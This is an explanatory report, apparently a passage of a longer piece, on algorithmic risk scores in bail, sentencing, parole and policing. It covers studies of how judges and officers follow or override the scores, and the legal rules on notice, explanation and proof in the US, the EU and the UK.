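To correct the scores, a judge, parole board member or police officer needs information the model lacks, such as a new job or a threat nobody recorded, and enough time to find it. They need to know where the model is weak, or they won't know which scores to doubt. They also have to be free to disagree without risking their career if the case goes badly. Even then, they can make matters worse by overriding a score that was right.

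### How well do judges predict without a score?

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known study of judges' own predictions and used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

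Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges detained would have come to court. The researchers therefore compared judges who saw similar cases but released different proportions of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and count the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest as detained. If eight of those ten were among the 18 who missed court, then 80 people remain free and ten miss court, four fewer than under the strict judge. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the lenient judge released all 90.

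For the city as a whole, they also had to use the behaviour of released people with similar records to estimate what detained people would have done if released. They calculated that an algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. A second model, which only imitated the judges' usual decisions, also did better than the judges. This suggests that the factors that led judges to depart from their usual decisions, such as a defendant's manner in court, misled them more often than they helped.

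The judges, however, may have had other aims or known things that the records leave out. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data using the economist Ashesh Rambachan's method for finding decisions that neither explanation can account for. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. Some of the other judges may have done so too. Still, the finding is more modest than the simulated gains might suggest, and those gains assume that judges would always follow the algorithm.

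### What judges do when they receive one

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Release without money bail became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override it by giving a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson 2018), a study of more than a million cases, found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose a little. Another Kentucky study, by Alex Albright, found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same risk level.

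Virginia's judges have used a risk score in sentencing people for drug and property crimes since 2002. The state hoped to keep out of prison the lowest-risk quarter of those who would otherwise be sent there. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, although youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending. Many judges regard young people as less blameworthy, so these overrides were not necessarily errors of prediction, and a study that counted them as errors would underrate the judges' ability to predict.

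Studies like these compare periods or places, so other changes could affect the results. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomising which bail hearings had a Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioner, who decides on bail at the first hearing, saw the score and a recommendation in half the cases.

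*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations when they saw the scores. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% were released without paying when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of all defendants whose scores were shown were arrested for a new offence while their cases were pending, compared with 27% of those whose scores were not shown, a difference that chance could easily explain. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

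Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The score may have been poor at telling defendants apart, since people with low and high scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on defendants' behavior. For example, the researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without payment but not if they had to pay low bail.

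That second reason could be enough to explain the result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data and found that judges agreed with the score's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. Even if every changed decision was right and bail could deter 5% of the defendants affected, outcomes would change for about three defendants in every 1,000. A trial of this size could not detect such a small effect.

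Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the score did not help the commissioner identify who needed bail. Following every recommendation would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the commissioner when given the same facts.

In a sister trial in four Utah counties, judges were instead harsher than the recommendations, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which covers 9,855 cases. Judges set cash bail when the recommendation was to release in 52.7% of all cases if they were not shown the score, and in 46.1% if they were. Even when shown the score, they rejected about 72% of recommendations to release.

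The Utah judges had little information that might justify disagreeing with the tool. They decided from a paper file, without holding a hearing or hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the results of any online record search the judge chose to make. Still, their disagreement may have been about policy rather than risk. Imai and colleagues find that whether the score improved decisions depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does in itself. The score made the judges more lenient, so the more harm one thinks cash bail does, the better the score looks.

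Most American courts treat recommendations from pretrial risk assessment tools as advice. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* cites studies showing that judges often ignore them, and concludes that the tools have therefore done little to reduce money bail and detention.

### Parole boards in Pennsylvania and New York

The most encouraging evidence comes from Berk's evaluation in Pennsylvania, which compared the parole board's decisions with and without his forecasts. The forecasts changed which prisoners the board released, but not how many, because the board treated prisoners forecast to commit violent crimes differently from those forecast to commit other crimes. Rearrests for both violent and other crimes appeared to fall.

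The weight this evidence deserves depends partly on the study's design. Berk (2017) called his comparison a close approximation to a natural randomised experiment. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, describe it as a randomised experiment, while Ben-Michael and colleagues class it as observational. Berk's own description is the safest to rely on, and it means that hidden differences between the groups are more of a concern than they were in Dane County. Berk also built the model, so an independent replication would be useful.

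New York's parole board seems to have made little use of its risk scores. A 2011 law directed the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted COMPAS. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group, later read 168 transcripts of hearings in which the board refused parole. Most of the prisoners had low-risk scores, and the board had refused them because of their original crimes.

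Laqueur and Copus trained a model on 4,168 men paroled between 2012 and 2015, then compared the parole board's choices with the model's recommendations. The board's choices were only weakly related to risk. About 31% of those it released were arrested within three years. The model predicts that 35% would have been arrested if the board had released everyone who applied.

The researchers checked their predictions on 6,784 men who were refused parole but later left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, and 11.7% were. A second check used men released in 2017, when the board became more generous. The model predicted that 15% would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. The refused men were therefore somewhat riskier than their records suggested, so the researchers repeated their calculations assuming that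 everyone still in prison was twice as risky as the model predicted.

| | Actual board, 2015 | Same number released, chosen by risk | More released, same arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants released | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Arrested within three years | 33% | 17% | No more than 33% |
| Arrested for a violent felony | 6% | 3% | No more than 6% |

In the right-hand column, the arrest rate stays the same but the number of arrests rises. Of 1,000 applicants, the board released 200, of whom 66 were arrested. If it had released 490 at the same arrest rate, about 162 would have been arrested. Many of the additional people would have left prison later anyway, so the board is partly choosing when to accept the risk. Laqueur and Copus also calculate that a board choosing by risk could have removed the racial gap in release rates with almost no trade-off.

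It is unclear whether the parole board misjudged risk or cared more about something else, but one comparison suggests the latter. Only about 1% of people paroled after second-degree murder were arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those paroled after third-degree burglary. A board that often refuses to release people convicted of second-degree murder may want to punish them further, or may fear the publicity if one of them killed again. In either case, a more accurate score would not change its decisions much.

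### Officers who usually agree

Spanish police officers have rarely changed the ratings from VioGén, the interior ministry's system for assessing women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire, the software rates the danger of further violence, and the rating determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms. They could raise a rating but not lower it. Police began using a new version of the system in 2025, after the audit.

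The New York Times reported in 2024 that Spanish judges had reviewed the cases of 98 women killed by partners or former partners, and that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. An officer could in principle have raised each of these ratings. But most women who go to the police get a low rating, so even a good system would put a fair number of the later victims in the low categories. The figure doesn't show how many of these deaths a more sceptical officer could have foreseen.

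Dutch probation officers formally had more freedom, because they could depart from OxRec's result in either direction if they gave reasons. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that their final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. The service told staff that the tool was only an aid, but they also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast suggested that an officer who disagreed with the tool could check how close the percentage was to the next category and adjust their own view accordingly.

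Even Dressel and Farid's online volunteers did better than chance, which suggests the coin-toss remark was too harsh. The remark also gave officers a poor reason to trust what they had learned from interviewing someone.

The software added to this pressure by showing OxRec's result immediately before asking for the officer's final judgement. This risks anchoring, where the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it. Officers could not see which answers had contributed most to the result, so they had little idea when to doubt it. Of five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said the tool counted as much as their own assessment, could settle a doubtful case, and left them with less to think through and justify. Others said they still had to explain their conclusions in full and could depart from the tool.

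Showing officers how a score is calculated may not be enough to get them to correct it. Staff using the tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences could see the points for each answer, but they agreed with the combined result even more often, in 82.1% of cases.

### Why a low override rate proves little

People checking a score can follow it when it is wrong or override it for bad reasons when it is sound. The Dutch inspectors worried mainly about officers following wrong scores. In American courts, the evidence is stronger for bad overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that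 the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events in a case.

Warning everyone to distrust the score might reduce one kind of failure and increase the other. The override rate isn't much help in choosing a remedy. For example, two hypothetical agencies each assess 1,000 people and change 50 ratings, or 5%. A rating is "wrong" here if it puts someone in a category that doesn't match their actual risk.

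| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings from the tool | 50 | 200 |
| Ratings changed by staff | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong ratings put right | 50 | 10 |
| Right ratings made wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong ratings after review | 0 | 230 |

Agency A's staff changed only the ratings that needed changing, while Agency B's staff changed ratings more or less at random, leaving most of the errors in place and adding new ones. The 5% figure alone does not distinguish the two agencies.

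Agreement also doesn't prove that people relied on the score. An officer and a formula that both consider a long criminal record will often reach the same answer independently. The Dutch figure of 78% doesn't measure how much officers relied on OxRec, because nobody knows what they would have concluded without it. Dane County's interim data do include that comparison. The commissioner's decisions matched the recommendations 75.5% of the time when the commissioner saw them and 69.9% when the commissioner didn't. The first figure alone would greatly overstate the score's influence.

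High override rates are just as hard to interpret. Utah's judges may have rejected so many recommendations because they misjudged risk, or because they thought the state's release policy was too lenient.

### Arrangements that make review more useful

An agency could cheaply have officers record their own estimate before seeing the software's score, and then give a final judgement. This would protect the first estimate from anchoring. It would also show the agency when officers changed their minds after seeing the score and, once outcomes are known, whether the change made their judgement more accurate. None of these studies tested this arrangement, so an agency should try it with some staff first.

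A person who overrides a score should have to name a fact that the score doesn't already include. A new job or a place in a treatment programme adds information, but a judge who cites a long record may be counting it twice. Judges with other legitimate reasons, such as a young defendant's lesser blame, should record those separately, so that nobody later mistakes a lenient decision for a wrong prediction. Kentucky's experience suggests that asking for a reason achieves little when any reason is accepted and nobody examines the answers.

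Someone therefore has to collect the overrides and compare them with what happened afterwards. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommends clearer override procedures and monitoring of their effects. Such monitoring can also reveal faults in the tool. For seven years, OxRec's swapped formulas understated the risk posed by detained people, while officers disagreed with the tool in about a fifth of cases. A tally of these disagreements might have exposed the fault if officers had often raised the ratings of detained people and lowered those of others, but there is no sign that anyone made one.

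If most judges do worse than the score when they override it and a few do better, a court could show judges the results of their own past overrides, or ask a second judge to review an override that would keep someone in jail. To measure these differences, the court would have to compare judges who see similar cases.

An agency can test whether a score improves decisions by randomly giving it to some decision-makers and not others, as Dane County did, and tracking what happens to the people they decide about. It can test responses such as bail and reminders the same way. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, not whether bail would change it, so two people can have the same score even if bail would deter only one of them. If bail really deters only about one defendant in 20, a court that wants fewer missed hearings may gain more from trying reminders or lifts to court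 than from a more accurate score.

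## What does the law require before a prediction may count against someone?

People whom police have stopped or a parole board has refused need rights they can enforce, because agencies can choose whether to review their scores more carefully. Depending on the country and the stage of the case, the law may entitle them to a lawful basis for the decision, notice that a prediction contributed to it, an explanation, a chance to correct the facts, and proof that the tool works, but few people can demand all five. Most of the rules are older than the software, and the main exception, the European Union's AI Act, does not yet apply in full.

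### A lawful basis for a stop

In the United States, an officer who stops someone to investigate a crime needs reasonable suspicion. This is a lower threshold than the probable cause needed for an arrest, but under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) the officer must be able to point to specific facts about the person. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself, though it can count together with other facts, such as running away when police appear.

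A place-based forecast gives an officer very little reason to suspect any one person. In the earlier PredPol example, a high-ranking box had about a 2% chance of a crime during a 12-hour shift. If 200 people pass through the box in that time, and any offender would be one of them, the chance that a particular passer-by is the offender is about 1 in 10,000. Even if a crime were certain, the chance would be only 1 in 200.

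In *United States v. Curry* (2020), the full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that police in Richmond, Virginia, had searched Billy Curry unlawfully. The officers were patrolling a housing project after a series of shootings when they heard gunfire nearby. They arrived in less than a minute, shone torches at several men who were walking away, and told them to lift their shirts. Curry did not fully comply, and after a struggle the officers found a revolver. The court held that the officers had no reason to suspect Curry in particular and that the emergency did not excuse the search. The ruling was narrower than a decision on predictive policing, although it is often cited as one.

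No computer forecast was used to justify the search, but a dissenting judge warned that the ruling would badly damage predictive policing, since sending officers to dangerous places achieves little if they can't act when shots are fired. Judges in the majority replied that forecasts can't reduce the constitutional rights of the people who live in those places. The case leaves open whether someone's own risk score can contribute to reasonable suspicion.

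Federal appeals courts have repeatedly held that a criminal record alone does not justify a stop. A score calculated from that record should not justify one either, because it gives the officer no new fact. Travel patterns are harder to judge. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a Border Patrol stop based on several innocent-looking facts, including that the driver had taken a back road around a checkpoint. A court might therefore accept an algorithm's flag as part of the case for a stop if the agency disclosed the facts behind it.

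In the Border Patrol's "whisper" stops, the prediction doesn't have to justify the stop, because an officer who sees a real traffic violation may stop the car whatever the true motive. The officer still needs reasonable suspicion to hold the driver longer than the traffic stop requires, for example while waiting for a drug dog.

### Local bans

Some American cities have gone further than the Constitution requires. A 2020 Santa Cruz ordinance bans predictive policing unless the city council finds, based on peer-reviewed research, that a technology protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans and Oakland passed bans in the following months, and Pittsburgh required council approval.

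A city's ban on forecasting can bind only its own departments, so the county sheriff and federal agents may keep using forecasts there. The ban is also hard to enforce when a vendor includes forecasting in a larger package, because the city has to know which features its officers have switched on.

### The European ban

The EU has banned one kind of person-based prediction in all its member states since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to anyone who sells an AI system for this purpose, puts it into service or uses it. Its wording has three important parts:

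- **The prediction.** The system must "assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence".
- **The basis.** The assessment must rest "solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their "personality traits and characteristics".
- **The exception.** The ban does not cover support for a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity.

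Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples of systems the ban probably covers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, lists several systems the ban does not cover.

| Use of AI | Position under the ban |
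|---|---|
| Predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Probably banned |
| Rating children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high rating | Probably banned |
| Choosing people for criminal tax investigation by birthplace, dual nationality and number of children | Normally banned |
| Forecasting which streets will have burglaries | Permitted |
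| Predicting offences by companies | Permitted |
| Predicting a person's administrative offences | Permitted |
| Helping to assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already connect to a crime | Permitted, but high-risk |

The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The European Commission accepts that other information can take an assessment outside the ban only if it is "real, substantial and meaningful", so an agency can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact. The Commission's guidelines also treat applying a group profile to an individual as profiling. A map of likely burglaries is therefore lawful, but software that rated a man as a likely burglar because he lived in a street marked on the map could be illegal.

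Pasco County's secret list of children, based on school grades and child-welfare records, resembles the banned example about children and would probably be illegal in Europe. Chicago's Strategic Subject List is a harder case because it was based on verifiable events, arrests and shootings, but police used it to predict future violence rather than to investigate a particular crime. A court would have to decide whether a criminal record is a substantial enough fact or only part of a profile.

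The Act still allows risk assessment for bail, sentencing and probation. The Commission's guidelines, released in February 2025, cite OxRec when discussing how crime prediction can help authorities that are short of resources. About a year later, Dutch inspectors reported that OxRec had never worked correctly.

The ban became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That might mean that agencies are complying, or that nobody has checked whether they are.

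### Notice that a prediction was used

People can't challenge a prediction they don't know about. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence, but if the police report gives speeding as the reason for a stop, the prosecutor may not know that an algorithm prompted it. Courts have sometimes ordered prosecutors to disclose more. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court told them to give a robbery defendant details of the facial-recognition search that led police to him, including the program's error rates.

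European law generally requires agencies to tell people when a high-risk AI system helps make a decision about them. For law enforcement, however, the AI Act refers to existing data-protection rules, which let police delay or withhold this information to protect an investigation. That may be reasonable while the investigation continues, but a person who is investigated and never charged may never learn about the prediction.

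### Loomis: an explanation and a chance to correct the facts

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the leading American decision on risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three risk scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

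The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years under supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because he could not check their accuracy, because they described a group instead of him, and because COMPAS took his sex into account.

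The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use the scores:

| A judge may consider the score when | A judge may not use the score |
|---|---|
| Diverting a low-risk offender from prison | To decide whether to imprison someone |
| Assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision | As the deciding factor in that assessment |
| Setting the terms of probation or supervision | To decide how severe a sentence should be |

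The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge of five things:

- The company keeps the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares people with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.
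- Its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison them, and these are often the same decision. The requirement for independent reasons doesn't help much, because a judge who chose prison because of the score can give the same written reasons as one who ignored it. The sentencing judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this.

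The main objection is that the weights are secret. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that relied partly on a confidential report the defendant had no chance to challenge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said Loomis's case was different because he had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. He could check its 21 listed answers, such as how many times he had been arrested, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

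Seeing the answers and the score lets a defendant correct a mistaken arrest count, but not find out whether the program gave the count too much weight. Nor could the defendant detect an error like OxRec's wrong weight for drug problems. The judge knew no more than Loomis did, which gives a defendant little protection.

Loomis thought COMPAS might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court could not settle the dispute because the method was secret, but it still concluded that using sex made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argued that the court had failed to protect due process. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

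Other states have given defendants more access to their risk assessments. In 2017 a Kansas appeals court ruled that a man was entitled to see his whole LSI-R assessment because the judge had used it to set the conditions of his probation. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial tools to public inspection, lets defendants see every calculation in their own score, and prevents companies from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case.

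*Loomis* is also of limited help to prisoners seeking parole. The Wisconsin court would doubt the constitutionality of a sentence decided by a score alone, but Louisiana lets a score rule out parole. The US Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz v. Nebraska* (1979) that prisoners have no constitutional right to release before their sentence ends. A state that creates an expectation of parole must follow a fair procedure. This usually means little more than a hearing and reasons for a refusal, and prisoners whose scores make them ineligible may not get the hearing.

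In the EU, the AI Act will give people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that seriously affect them. Data-protection law already restricts decisions made without human involvement. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Dutch probation officers usually agreed with the risk tool OxRec, so a defendant could at least argue that the same reasoning applied to its scores.

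### Proof that the tool works

In an American federal trial, an expert who relies on software must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule may not apply if no expert testifies, such as when a technician presents a facial-recognition match without knowing how the program works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin also points out in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

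Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same tests to machine output presented without an expert. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no problem to fix yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

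The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal courts' evidence rules, decided in May not to recommend the rule for now. It wrote a new version limited to artificial intelligence. Under that version, the party offering the evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

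Proposed Rule 707 is not law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. In June the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that a symposium on whether the rule is needed was scheduled for October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

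Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and its existing exceptions would help courts decide which AI statements to admit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

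Neither proposal would affect most of the risk scores discussed so far. The federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to bail or sentencing. The Wisconsin court refused for the same reason to consider whether COMPAS would pass the test for expert evidence at trial. A judge could therefore consider an untested score when setting a prison term, even though a prosecutor might have to prove that a program is reliable before a jury hears about its match.

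### Europe's high-risk systems

The AI Act is broader because it regulates the system before anyone uses it. The Act classes AI that assesses the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement as high-risk, unless the Act bans it outright. The provider must manage risks, check the training data, document how the system works, keep logs, and test its accuracy. The agency using the system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights.

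The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning and to protect all high-risk systems against attacks such as data poisoning. Ordinary validation tends to miss both problems.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Lawmakers said the delay was necessary because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They did not postpone the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling.

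Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already use comply with the high-risk rules, unless the design changes significantly after those rules start to apply. This gives agencies an incentive to leave old tools unchanged, because an agency that redesigns one in 2028 has to comply at once. Data-protection and equality law apply in the meantime. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found that the Dutch probation service had not carried out the required data-protection impact assessment for any of its four risk tools.

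### Does OxRec count as AI?

These duties apply only if a tool is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The system may adapt once in use, but it doesn't have to.

The Dutch inspectorate concluded that OxRec is AI because a computer had calculated its weights from Swedish prison records, labelled with whether and when each prisoner had reoffended. The inspectorate called this supervised machine learning, even though the method, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s. It decided that the three tools for sexual offences were not AI, because people had devised their scoring rules.

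Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), find the argument about OxRec plausible but far from settled. In classical regression, a researcher chooses the variables and how they combine, and the computer calculates only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations itself, for example by treating young people with many convictions as a separate risk group. A court could decide that only the second kind of model infers enough to count as AI.

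Drawing the line there is a problem because computer scientists also use the term machine learning for some methods as simple as OxRec's. Naive Bayes, which is common in spam filters, finds weights within a structure that somebody chose in advance, as OxRec does. Bijlsma and colleagues note that researchers usually separate the two fields by purpose, with statistics explaining relationships and machine learning predicting new cases. OxRec predicts new cases, so by that test it belongs with machine learning.

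They are less persuaded by the inspectorate's exclusion of the other three tools, which also came from statistical research. The Act's exception for rules written entirely by people seems meant for simple software, such as a program that sorts customers by their last purchase. If OxRec is AI, the other three might be too, unless staff score them on paper, because then they are not machine-based. The Act could therefore cover a tool when a computer scores it but not when staff score the same questions by hand.

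A broad definition of AI could bring much of the ordinary statistics used in education, finance and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect people's liberty, which the Act expressly treats as high-risk. The Commission's guidance leans towards the broad reading but is not binding, so the Court of Justice will have to decide. The broad reading makes more sense for someone facing prison, because a wrong score does the same damage whether it comes from a neural network or a regression.

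### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and no general ban on predicting individual offending, but police and probation services must comply with data-protection, equality and human-rights law. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, police needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision about someone without human involvement. The Act lets them do so more widely, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. People are normally entitled to receive information about the decision, contest it and have a human review it, but police can delay these safeguards to protect an investigation.

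In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the strongest British precedent on proof, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to protect its trade secrets did not excuse this failure. A British force that bought a secret risk score would probably have the same duty to check for bias, which is much stricter than what Wisconsin required for COMPAS.

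The rules on notice are weaker. Central government departments must publish records of their significant algorithmic tools, but police forces do not have to. Someone on a police list may therefore have good grounds to challenge it but no way to find out that it exists.

### Which remedy would catch which failure?

Critics of prediction often want it banned, as Amnesty International UK proposed in 2025. A ban has a practical advantage, since nobody has to understand the software to enforce it. Defenders of risk scores usually prefer validation and better training. They point out that judges and officers will still make predictions without the tools, and often worse ones. Other proposals fall between these positions, such as publishing the formulas, as Idaho does, or having outsiders audit them. The cases in earlier sections suggest that each remedy works against different failures.

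| Failure | Most likely to catch or prevent it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec's swapped formulas | An audit of the code, or validation of the scores officers actually saw | Publishing the correct formula |
| The disputed answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form | Showing him the form, with a right to correct it | Validation of the tool |
| Crimes that police recorded as lesser offences | An audit that rechecks individual reports | Validation against the same records |
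| ICE's removal of the option to recommend release | Public notice of changes, or an audit of the recommendations | Validation of the risk ratings |
| Traffic stops that hide a Border Patrol flag | Notice to the defence | Publishing general accuracy figures |
| Louisiana's automatic bar on parole | A ban on letting a score decide the outcome | Disclosure, validation or audit of the score |
| Repeated home visits in Pasco County | A ban on the practice, or a constitutional lawsuit | A more accurate score |

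Disclosure helps mainly when someone has the time and skill to use it, as the Dutch inspectors did with OxRec's published formula. An audit can also be too narrow, as in Washington, D.C., where the auditors did not recheck individual crime reports.

A complete ban on person-based prediction would have prevented most of the harm in the table, but it would also rule out harmless uses, such as offering counselling to people at high risk of being shot. A narrower rule could forbid officials from detaining someone or refusing to release them based on a score alone. That rule would have given Calvin Alexander a parole hearing in Louisiana and still let the prison use TIGER to plan his treatment.

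A defendant with a few minutes before a bail hearing can notice that a form lists a conviction he never had, but he can't test a formula on thousands of old cases. The law can reasonably leave it to him to dispute the facts, as long as it requires the agency to prove before the hearing that the tool works.
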